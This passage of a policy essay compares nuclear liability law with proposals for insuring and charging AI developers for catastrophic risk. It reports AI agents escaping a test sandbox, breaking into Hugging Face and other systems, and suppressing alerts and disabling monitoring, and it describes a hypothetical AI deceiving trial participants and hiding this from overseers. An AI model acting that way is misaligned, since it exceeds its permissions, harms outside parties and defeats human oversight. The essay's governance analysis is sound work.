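If five developers each give $1 million, the project gets $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million and nobody else contributes, the government adds nothing. This directs public money toward research that several rivals find useful. But a developer posing as five donors could turn $5 million into $25 million, so the government would have to check where contributions came from.

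### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

Developers have a reason to understate their own risk, and nobody can check a 1-in-100,000 estimate against what happens. Trout would therefore pay respondents based on their scores under the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the group will choose each answer.

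Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use the method to train language models to stop agreeing with users who are wrong. They set out the formula, which in slightly different notation gives a respondent who chooses answer k a score of

log(aₖ / gₖ) + α × Σ aⱼ log(yⱼ / aⱼ), summed over every answer j.

Here a is the share of the group that chose an answer, g is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and y is the respondent's own prediction. The first term is positive if the respondent's answer is more common than the group predicted. The second term is zero if the respondent's prediction is perfect and negative otherwise, and α sets its weight.

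Suppose the government asks 100 experts whether a system has more than a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Forty say yes and sixty say no. The geometric mean of their predictions is about 26 percent for yes and 71 percent for no. With α = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the scores are:

| Experts | Answer | Share they predict will say yes | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
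|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | 40% | +0.60 | 0 | +0.60 |
| 60 | No | 20% | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.40 |

The method rewards answers that are more common than expected, so a majority answer can still lose points. Most of the experts said no, but they lost points because even more people had been expected to say no.

An honest answer can earn a higher score because people who hold an opinion usually think it is more common than their opponents do. The experts who said no expected only 20 percent of the group to say yes. If they had been right, no would have scored about +0.08 and yes −0.20. The experts who said yes expected 40 percent to say yes. If they had been right, yes would have scored +0.60 and no −0.25. So each expert expected to score best by answering honestly.

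This depends on several assumptions. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and receive independent evidence. Lehmann points out that real respondents often start from very different beliefs, and experts on AI risk seem to. The group also has to be large enough for rare answers to show up. For example, an expert who expects one colleague in 16 to choose a particular answer can't be scored properly in a group of five.

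Collusion is a bigger problem. Suppose all 100 experts agree to say no and to predict that everyone else will too. The actual and predicted shares are then both 100 percent, so everyone scores zero. Honest experts would also average zero, because the scores always add up to zero when α = 1, so the group loses nothing by lying. If the lie cuts a developer's estimated risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the developer's fee falls from $100 million to $10 million.

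Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a whole group cannot raise its score for answers above the honest level by agreeing on a common answering rule. This is only mildly reassuring, because the colluders' reward would come from the lower fee. The government could set α below 1 so that honest groups earned more in total than unanimous liars, but the extra pay would have to outweigh savings of $90 million. It could also survey hundreds of outsiders, though many of the best-informed people work for developers or hope to.

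We have little evidence of how the method performs with real money at stake. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding honesty without checking the truth, and concluded that nobody should use them in policy yet. Most experiments on the Bayesian Truth Serum just told people that honesty would earn them the most, which often worked. In one study, people who were asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77 percent of their earnings. Those told that honesty paid said 47 percent, close to the 44 percent given by people who had to hand over the money. But a developer with $90 million at stake would hire someone to check whether honesty really did pay the most. In an experiment on a simpler, related method, players soon learned to coordinate on false answers, and were less truthful than people on flat pay.

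Lehmann describes a simpler option called reciprocal scoring, which rewards a group if its median estimate is close to another group's. In a trial with 1,284 people, a version of this method produced forecasts almost as accurate as those from people paid for correct predictions. However, reciprocal scoring might discourage experts from using information that the other group lacks, and developers' private information is the main reason to include them in the survey.

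### Weil's punitive damages

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would wait for an accident small enough that victims can still sue and the developer can still pay. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, so the developer would owe them $10 million in ordinary damages.

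But nobody could have been sure that the harm from a system that does this would be so limited. Suppose the jury decides that releasing it created a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $2 billion, so Weil would award each victim another $20 million in punitive damages.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives his general formula for one victim's punitive award:

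S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected loss from catastrophes too large to compensate. C_P is the harm this victim suffered, and C_T is the total compensable harm the system could have been expected to cause. E_P measures how much precautions against the victim's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury would also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they would reduce it by only 10 percent. E_A is the average of this measure over all compensable harm. A developer would therefore pay more for an accident if the precautions against it would also do more to prevent a catastrophe.

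The award has to be much larger if the warning accident is itself unlikely. Take the 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, which is $100 million in expectation. If the only accident that could reveal the danger has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, the developer will almost always escape punishment. To make it expect to pay $100 million, the court has to award 1,000 times that much, or $100 billion:

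| Chance of the warning accident | Warning accidents per catastrophe | Award needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | $100 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $1 trillion |

Weil's formula produces the same awards if C_T is the harm expected in advance. But he suggests that juries could estimate C_T from the harm the system actually did. In the $100 billion case, that would reduce the total award to $100 million, and the developer would expect to pay only $100,000. His clinical trial example has the same problem, because $2 billion is the right award only if an accident of that kind was certain to happen.

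A $100 billion award would bankrupt a developer worth $50 billion, so the rule can run into the limit it was supposed to avoid. Weil answers in *Your AI Breaks It?* that this depends on how common warning accidents are. Punitive damages can cover losses up to 1,000 times the most that insurance can pay if there are 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, but they cover too little if there are only ten. With policies of $10 billion, the 100 warnings per catastrophe in our example would cover a $1 trillion loss but not a $10 trillion one. If warnings prove too rare, Weil would consider having the government approve AI systems before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

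Bankruptcy also weakens his protection against developers that suppress warning accidents. Normally, a developer that halved the chance of a warning accident without making a catastrophe less likely would gain nothing, because each award would double. But a developer that can pay only $50 billion would pay that amount after an accident either way. Halving the chance of a warning accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would cut its expected payment from $50 million to $25 million, giving it a reason to suppress the accidents that are supposed to alert everyone else.

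American law is another obstacle. Victims usually have to prove malice or recklessness to get punitive damages, and the Constitution limits how far these can exceed ordinary damages. Weil's clinical trial award would be 200 times the harm, and a $100 billion award for a $10 million accident would be 10,000 times the harm. Congress has also restricted punitive damages after nuclear accidents. Weil told AXRP that courts were unlikely to make the changes he wants, but that legislatures could. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) also recommends expanding punitive damages to cover uninsurable risks.

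### Whose estimate should count?

Trout argues that his program makes better use of private information than the alternatives and shows developers more clearly what they must fix to pay less. Both points are fair objections to Weil's approach. Under punitive damages, a developer has to guess how a jury would judge an accident that may never happen. It also has a reason not to write down its worries, since victims' lawyers could use them in court. Under Trout's program, the developer gets a bill before anything goes wrong, but a $100 million bill is a clear signal only if the experts explain how they calculated it.

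Weil doubts that a government could set such a charge well. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a carbon tax is easy to calculate. AI has no equivalent unit, since one developer's model may be far more dangerous than another's of the same size. A jury knows more because it decides after a particular system has failed in a particular way. Weil also thinks developers understand their systems better than Congress or a regulator could, and that liability gives developers a reason to use that knowledge.

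This is a stronger argument against officials writing safety rules than against Trout's survey, because developers answer the survey. The jury's advantage is also limited, because Weil wants the jury to estimate the risk that a reasonable developer would have seen before release. He accepts that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of its size. A government could combine the two approaches by charging a fee before release and asking the experts to revise it after each accident.

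Jury mistakes can reduce what a developer pays on average, even if they don't systematically err in one direction, because a bankrupt developer can't pay the largest awards. Weil is not very worried about mistakes of this unbiased kind. But if juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $190 billion when the correct amount is $100 billion, a developer worth $50 billion would pay either $10 billion or $50 billion, for an average of $30 billion. It would pay $50 billion if every jury got the number right.

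The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed removing most of this discretion. His formula multiplies damages according to how many danger signs from a fixed list were present in the accident. Weil thinks the formula is arbitrary and that juries would still argue over items such as whether a system was improving itself. The formula would at least make awards easier for developers and insurers to predict.

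### Posting the money in advance

A bond posted before a system's release would avoid the problem of collecting money from a bankrupt developer. The developer would have to forfeit it after a smaller accident that warns of a catastrophe, because the threat of losing a deposit would add little deterrence against a catastrophe that destroys the world.

A bond large enough to cover the harm in our example would be too expensive. A developer worth $50 billion could not post $100 billion. Even if it could, and tying up money cost 5 percent a year, the deposit would cost $5 billion a year to guard against an expected loss of $100 million. A $2 billion bond would be affordable at $100 million a year, but with a 1-in-1,000 chance of forfeiting it, only about $2 million of the developer's expected cost would depend on how safe the system was.

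Catastrophe bonds raise the deposit from investors instead. AI Frontiers estimates that investors would demand 10 to 14 percent a year for a bond on which they expected to lose 2 percent. At that rate, five developers each paying $10 million a year would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Even $500 million is only one twenty-thousandth of a $10 trillion loss, though the cover might grow to $5 billion within years.

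One suggestion is to set the money aside without waiting for a lawsuit, as soon as an AI system gains control of more than a certain amount of resources without permission, and release it once a court confirms who is liable. A reader of the article objected that the catastrophes people worry about would leave no courts and nobody to measure anything. That is true of the catastrophe itself, but a bond triggered by a near miss would still work.

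### Borrowing from terrorism insurance

Insurers cut back terrorism cover after the September 11 attacks, so in 2002 Congress set up a program that requires them to offer it to businesses. Insurers pay the first losses, the government pays most of the rest above a threshold, and the Treasury later recovers some or all of its money through surcharges on premiums. Unlike the backstop for large reactor accidents, the program commits the government to paying a share of the losses.

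Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) think the program's yearly loss exercise is the part most worth copying for AI. Treasury officials describe an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers calculate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, involving nuclear power plants and a large release of radiation, was estimated to cost more than $240 billion. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017. The program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

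An AI version would be cheap and probably useful, since it could show which losses would fall on the same insurers and how much would be left for the government. Carpenter and colleagues recognize that AI disasters could be global and trigger one another, which would make their losses much harder to estimate than those from a plane crash in Virginia.

They also hope the exercise would calm excessive fears, because underwriters would give less weight to implausible disasters. That seems doubtful, since the exercise asks insurers how much a scenario would cost, not how likely it is. It could help estimate D in Trout's fee formula, but experts disagree at least as much about p.

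### When the experts are thousands of times apart

Suppose everyone agrees that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion but not on how likely a new system is to cause it:

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Fee under Trout's program | Weil's award, if the warning accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1 million | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $100 billion |
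| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 trillion |

If half the experts choose the top row and half the bottom, the ordinary average of their fees is about $5 billion, while the geometric mean is $100 million. Even if the Bayesian Truth Serum revealed what every expert honestly believed, somebody would still have to choose between these averages, which differ by a factor of 50. The ordinary average is the right one for an expected loss if each group is equally likely to be correct, but it gives a few very worried experts enormous influence over the fee.

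Under Weil's rule, a jury would hear the same argument. A developer that believed the lowest estimate might also ignore the threat of an award, because it would not expect the accident. Weil would address this by requiring insurance, which brings in a more cautious party. A bond does less to correct overconfidence, since a developer sure of getting its deposit back sees only the cost of tying up the money. Trout's fee works best against overconfidence, because even an overconfident developer has to pay it.

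Charging developers a fee for risk works well when they can pay it and a wrong estimate can be corrected later. Suppose a system would bring society $1 billion in benefits. If all the experts put the expected loss between $1 million and $100 million, the government should charge a fee and let the developer proceed. If they all put it between $10 billion and $1 trillion, even the lowest estimate exceeds the benefits, and prohibiting the system is simpler than agreeing on a fee.

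Licensing makes most sense when some estimates are higher than the benefit and others are lower, as in the table. The government can then require the developer to produce better evidence before release. Weil himself thinks a developer that sees a one-in-a-million chance of extinction should wait, perhaps six months, until better safety tools exist. If the system's benefits are worth $1 billion a year, that delay costs $500 million. The delay is worth the money if the $10 billion estimate is right and waiting halves the risk, but not if the $1 million estimate is right.

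Weil is skeptical of yes-or-no licensing decisions by the government. He would rather have a regulator decide how much insurance an AI system needs, and let the developer release the system if an insurer will sell a policy the developer can afford. This should work for losses an insurer can pay. But an insurer with $10 billion at stake has no more reason to prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe than a $10 billion one, so its willingness to sell a policy is not much evidence that the larger risk is acceptable.

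Weil thinks a ban on AI systems above a certain level of capability probably could not pass in the United States and would be extraordinarily difficult to enforce worldwide. But he concedes that only a ban would prevent a disaster caused by a system that everyone had good reason to think was safe. No fee, bond or jury award would stop the developer from releasing that system, because nobody would have seen a risk to charge for.

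## Where does the comparison between reactors and AI break down?

The comparison is weakest for models that anyone can download and for losses that no country could pay for. It also gives Congress little reason to cap AI developers' liability, because developers are already building without a cap. The other differences matter less, because a carefully written law could deal with most of them and because reactor accidents were never as easy to define or predict as people making the comparison tend to assume.

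### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of the comparison because the harm spread from a developer's premises to another company without anyone intending it. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it had turned off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other computers and confined them to an isolated test environment. The models found a way onto the internet, reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

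About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with its public models. The company later said that the datasets the agents opened included five customer datasets.

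California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and that its experiments are a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The complaint says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major developer had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

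### When has an AI accident happened?

Instruments can measure how much radiation has left a reactor site, but lawmakers have to define what counts as an AI accident because no instrument can detect one. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, expects disputes over which incidents insurance should cover and how much coverage each level of severity needs.

California has already tried to write a definition. Its 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

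- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a death or injury results.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

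Nobody died in the break-in, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. KQED reported that OpenAI therefore did not have to report it, and that the law also excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The second reason is debatable, since the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. But lawmakers created the main gap deliberately. A California Legislature analysis of the bill records that they narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

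The result depends heavily on the definition:

| Test | What it requires | Would the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| The NRC's "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", adapted to AI | A substantial release off the site and substantial damage there | Probably not: the agents got out, but did limited damage |
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception | Probably not |
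| Trout's Critical AI Occurrence | A catastrophic loss, or an event that could easily have caused one | Arguable |

The nuclear trigger also depends on judgment, because the NRC has to decide what counts as "substantial" damage. A law for AI could similarly set a dollar threshold and name an official to apply it. This difference therefore only slightly weakens the precedent when there are real losses to add up.

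Near misses are harder to judge, because people could argue for years about whether the Hugging Face agents might easily have caused a catastrophe. A simpler trigger would be an AI system leaving the environment its developer had confined it to and entering an outsider's computers without permission. Investigators can often establish this from computer records, much as they can use a radiation monitor to tell that something has escaped from a reactor. But this trigger would cover many minor incidents, so it would suit a duty to report better than a large penalty.

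### Who is the operator?

A reactor has one licensed operator and stays in one place. Harm from AI may involve the developer that trained the model, the business that deployed it, the person who gave it instructions and an attacker who tampered with it. Tran imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is easier to hold responsible than the developer, but it may be too small to pay.

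The break-in is a much easier case because OpenAI had trained the models, set the task, turned off the filters and supplied the computers. A law that channelled liability to the developer would have sent every claim to OpenAI, even though its agents also exploited stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

If Congress had copied the Price-Anderson Act for AI, OpenAI's insurers would have paid for the damage at Hugging Face and handled any claims from Hugging Face's customers. The claims would probably have been far too small to require contributions from other developers. OpenAI would have paid for repairs to its own systems, as a reactor operator does. But it would have kept its usual legal defenses, because the break-in was probably not serious enough to trigger a waiver of them. Hugging Face might have had to prove that OpenAI was careless, unless state law already made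 OpenAI strictly liable.

California's suit has a different purpose. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The state wants a court to order changes, take any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two OpenAI entities. The penalties would not compensate Hugging Face. They would total $400,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, or $5 billion if it instead counted a million misled users.

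With a reactor, the NRC would have investigated and could have ordered changes without suing. With OpenAI, the states acted separately. Iowa led a group of 15 that demanded answers from the company, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama, a member of that group, then opened its own investigation.

Identifying the operator was also harder than it would be at a nuclear plant. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not notice what its agents had done until well after Hugging Face had contained them. If OpenAI had never made the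 connection, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue. A pool could pay for such cases, as British motor insurers jointly compensate people hit by untraced drivers.

Nuclear law also offers a reasonable way to assign liability for harm caused by attackers. Kierans and colleagues point out that an operator remains liable for harm done by outsiders if its security was inadequate. Tran adds that the international nuclear conventions do not excuse operators even when terrorists cause the damage. An AI developer could similarly be held liable for damage done with a model stolen from it, since it was in the best position to guard the model.

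The comparison breaks down when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can no longer monitor or withdraw the model, and anyone who downloads it can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model in the cloud and that agent harms another company. If the original developer has to pay, it is liable for uses it cannot control and may stop publishing its weights. If whoever runs the model has to pay, victims may have to seek compensation from an anonymous user or a start-up with no money.

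Congress could require insurance before a developer publishes a model's weights, because publication is the last decision the developer fully controls. But the insurer would then be covering everything anyone might later do with the model, indefinitely, and nothing in the Price-Anderson Act solves this problem.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown by multiplying the chances of the failures that lead to it. Suppose a reactor loses power from the grid once every 20 years, and each of its two backup generators has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the reactor loses all power about once in

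20 × 100 × 100 = 200,000 years.

The engineers repeat this for every chain of failures they can think of and add up the results. The method works only if they notice when one event can cause several failures. If a flood that comes once in 1,000 years would cut the grid connection and disable both generators, the true risk is about 200 times higher than the calculated risk. The tsunami at Fukushima did something very similar.

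Shared causes are an even bigger problem with AI. Suppose a test environment fails to contain an agent once in 100 tests, and the monitoring system misses one escape in 100. If these failures were independent, there would be one unnoticed escape in 10,000 tests. But an agent clever enough to escape may also be able to hide from the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the escapes, the figure is one in 200. According to the California complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

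The blogger aashishreddy argues that nuclear insurers could model their risk because reactor designs were fairly stable, physics limited how they could fail, and past incidents provided data. AI models change quickly, fail in ways that developers poorly understand, and have no record of catastrophes. This contrast is fair for the two industries today, but early reactors were less predictable than it suggests. Their first insurers had no accidents to learn from, and experts' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of 10,000.

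The blogger is only partly right that the nuclear scheme worked because harm was easy to trace to a reactor, whereas a model might contribute to a biological attack through several intermediate steps. An evacuation was easy to trace to Three Mile Island, but a cancer was not, and 2,000 people lost their cases. Both industries could use rules that presume causation in certain circumstances. For AI, detailed records of what a model did would also help.

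Insurers of AI already have more incidents to study than reactor insurers did in 1957. If the complaint is right, one developer alone had more than 80 losses of control. The Decoder reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, documented dozens more across the major developers and wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones. CSIS proposes a federal database modeled on the one for aviation hazard reports. Kierans and colleagues recommend borrowing the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to operate.

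These measures would help insurers estimate how often controls fail, though not how much damage the worst failure would do. Insurers would also have to repeat the work every few months, because a new AI model can have abilities that its predecessor lacked. Reactors change slowly, so an engineer's model of one can remain useful for decades. The faster pace of AI is a good reason to review cover before each major model release instead of once a year, but it does not make insurance impossible. Insurers were able to cover reactors before anyone could estimate the risk well because they limited how much they could lose.

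### Rivals instead of neighbors

A pool of a few developers would suffer badly if one failed, as the earlier example of five developers showed. Competition would also make it harder for developers to inspect one another. Reactor operators could lend one another inspectors because a utility in New York had little to fear from showing its control room to a utility in California, but AI developers would be showing their methods to companies that want to take their customers.

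Trout describes developers' competition for market share as an existential race, and that competition has undermined their safety promises. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development under certain conditions.

Trout thinks a shared reputation could push the other way, since an AI version of Three Mile Island would hurt every developer. The Hugging Face break-in gives this some support. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development after a series of such incidents. But California sued only OpenAI, and its rivals may have gained customers from its embarrassment, whereas reactor operators feared that one more accident could close them all.

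The difference weakens the case for peer inspection more than the case for pooling money. Developers could still be required to help compensate one another's victims, but an insurer or regulator should employ the inspectors and keep their findings confidential from competing developers.

### How far the damage can spread

People far from a reactor are usually safer than people nearby because radioactive material thins out as it spreads, but distance gives no such protection from software. Tran classifies reactor accidents as relatively simple risks with long-lasting effects, because it is fairly clear where the harm is. AI could also cause fast and complicated failures, such as attacks on critical infrastructure in several countries at once, or slow ones that nobody can trace to a single source.

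The $16.3 billion available under the Act would cover about 29 percent of the cost of the worst accident modeled at the Fermi 2 reactor, but less than 0.2 percent of the cost of a $10 trillion AI catastrophe. The 1957 fund was still of some use even though it also fell far short of the worst case.

A fund might also reduce the risk of losses it could never pay for. Poor isolation and monitoring could lead to a $1 billion accident or a $10 trillion one, so an insurer that made developers fix them would reduce the chance of both. The insurer would still have no financial incentive to reduce losses above its policy limit. The precedent is therefore useful for catastrophes that a country could afford. For larger ones, governments would need measures such as charging for the risk in advance or prohibiting the system.

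### Licenses came before insurance

Congress began requiring licenses for private reactors in 1954, three years before it passed the Price-Anderson Act. The regulator could therefore make insurance a condition of the license, inspect the plant and shut it down. The United States has no comparable license for AI models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and avoid misleading statements about those risks, but developers do not need the state's permission to train or release a model.

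This seriously weakens the comparison, because nuclear insurers relied on the regulator's inspections and were backed by its authority. The blogger aashishreddy suggests regulating AI companies instead of individual models, since nuclear regulators oversee licensed operators instead of separate components. This would suit insurers, who could examine a developer's management and monitoring as a whole. But the NRC licenses individual reactors as well as overseeing the companies that run them, and a well-managed developer's next model could still be unsafe.

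A compulsory insurance law could act as a simple license if developers needed a policy before they could operate. They would need cover before they tested a dangerous model, and preferably before they finished training it, just as a reactor's operator needs insurance before it starts the reactor rather than when it first sells electricity. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a new model, but requiring insurance only at that point could be too late, because one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in had not been released.

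### What would Congress get in return for a cap?

Reactor companies had bargaining power in 1957 because they said they would not build without liability protection. AI developers have already built and sold their models without a liability cap, so offering one now would take away part of victims' claims without creating a new industry.

Public money is also harder to justify for AI. Tran argues that AI does not clearly provide a public good in the way vaccines do, and that a government guarantee could leave the public with the losses while private companies kept the profits. Tran sees a better case for public money where the government takes part in the risky activity.

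Developers may still want Congress to set one set of federal rules. OpenAI already faced lawsuits from at least eight states over harm from ChatGPT when California sued over the break-in, and it might accept compulsory insurance and strict liability in return for uniform rules. Businesses that use AI may also have some bargaining power, because they could use it less if their insurers excluded it from coverage. CSIS warns that a lack of insurance could slow adoption.

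Neither possibility is a good argument for capping the responsible developer's liability. Federal rules could replace conflicting state rules without a cap, and customers could be covered if developers had to insure the models they sell. The difference in bargaining power therefore removes most of the historical case for a cap, but not the case for compulsory insurance. That could change if developers or their essential suppliers refused to work without a cap, as the makers of reactor parts did.

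### Harm in other countries

A reactor accident begins in one country, even if the fallout crosses a border. Western European countries agreed on common liability rules in the 1960 Paris Convention, and a wider group followed with the Vienna Convention in 1963. Both channel claims to the operator and to the courts of the country where the accident happened. The Paris Convention now provides for at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the government of the operator's country and €300 million from the member countries together.

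Even this system had large gaps. Until the late 1980s, a victim in a Vienna Convention country had no automatic claim after an accident in a Paris Convention country. The Soviet Union belonged to neither convention when fallout from Chernobyl spread across Europe in 1986, and it paid its neighbors nothing. China, which runs many reactors, still belongs to neither.

AI can make such gaps much more common. According to LawAI, OpenAI has admitted that its agents also took over a German wiki to exchange messages and broke into an Australian government health portal. These were accidents at an American company, so an American law could let foreign victims claim from the company's insurance. Because several of the leading developers are American, such a law would cover a large part of the problem without a treaty.

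Foreign AI developers are harder to regulate. Congress could require them to show proof of insurance before selling to American customers, as it already does for large foreign ships that might spill oil in American waters. But a ship has to enter the country, while anyone can download a published model from abroad. Tran also expects rivalry between the United States and China to make an agreement on liability difficult, since neither would want to reveal much about its systems. Poorer countries might be unable to meet insurance requirements as high as those under the Paris Convention.

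Borders limit what a national law could achieve, but they are a poor reason not to pass one. The United States protected people living near its reactors for decades before most of the world had comparable rules. The European Union is also making it easier to claim compensation for defective AI software, under rules that Axios said were due in December 2026.

### Is AI just a normal technology?

Some researchers reject the nuclear comparison entirely. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI, like electricity or the internet, will change society greatly, but over decades and under human control. If so, most of its risks would depend on how people use it, so ordinary courts and the regulators of medicine, finance and other industries could deal with them.

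This is a strong argument against applying nuclear rules to a chatbot that promises a nonexistent discount. It is less convincing for catastrophes, because normal industries can cause those too. An oil company can spill more oil than it can pay to clean up, and governments require drillers and shipowners to show they have money available. Someone who regards AI as entirely normal could still want its largest developers to carry insurance.

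Kierans and colleagues respond to a related objection by Kapoor. Critics say that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is not under central control, does not face clear physical limits and does not cause distinct catastrophes. Kierans and colleagues agree, but reply that they are comparing AI with civilian power plants, not weapons.

Their answer removes the misleading parallel with an arms race, but it only partly addresses the objection, because a power plant also has physical limits and a meltdown is also a distinct event. They then compare a meltdown with a takeover by an AI system that pursues its own goals. This choice is unfortunate because nobody could insure against a takeover. A large cyberattack by escaped AI agents would be a much closer match.

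*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison often point out that AI has many more uses than nuclear technology, is harder to detect and changes faster. Hatz replies that a precedent can still be informative when the technologies differ, including by showing which policies are unlikely to work. That is right, but it is a better reason to study the Price-Anderson Act than to copy it. Each part of the Act still needs a justification for AI that doesn't depend on the comparison.

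### The parts that still work

Strict liability passes that test easily because it does not require a reliable estimate of the odds, a large pool or a cap. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law that would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and it compares them to companies that use explosives.

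The requirement to prove funds before a dangerous activity begins also carries over to AI, as long as developers must meet it before testing and not only before release. Channelling liability to the developer works for models that the developer runs on its own computers. Pooling can work too, but AI developers would need more protection against a member's bankruptcy than reactor operators do.

The Act's rules for handling claims may be the easiest part to copy. Congress could send all lawsuits over an AI accident to a single federal court and let insurers make emergency payments without asking victims to give up their claims. If an escaped AI agent disabled the computers at 50 hospitals, insurers could pay for extra staff that week and dispute who owed what later.
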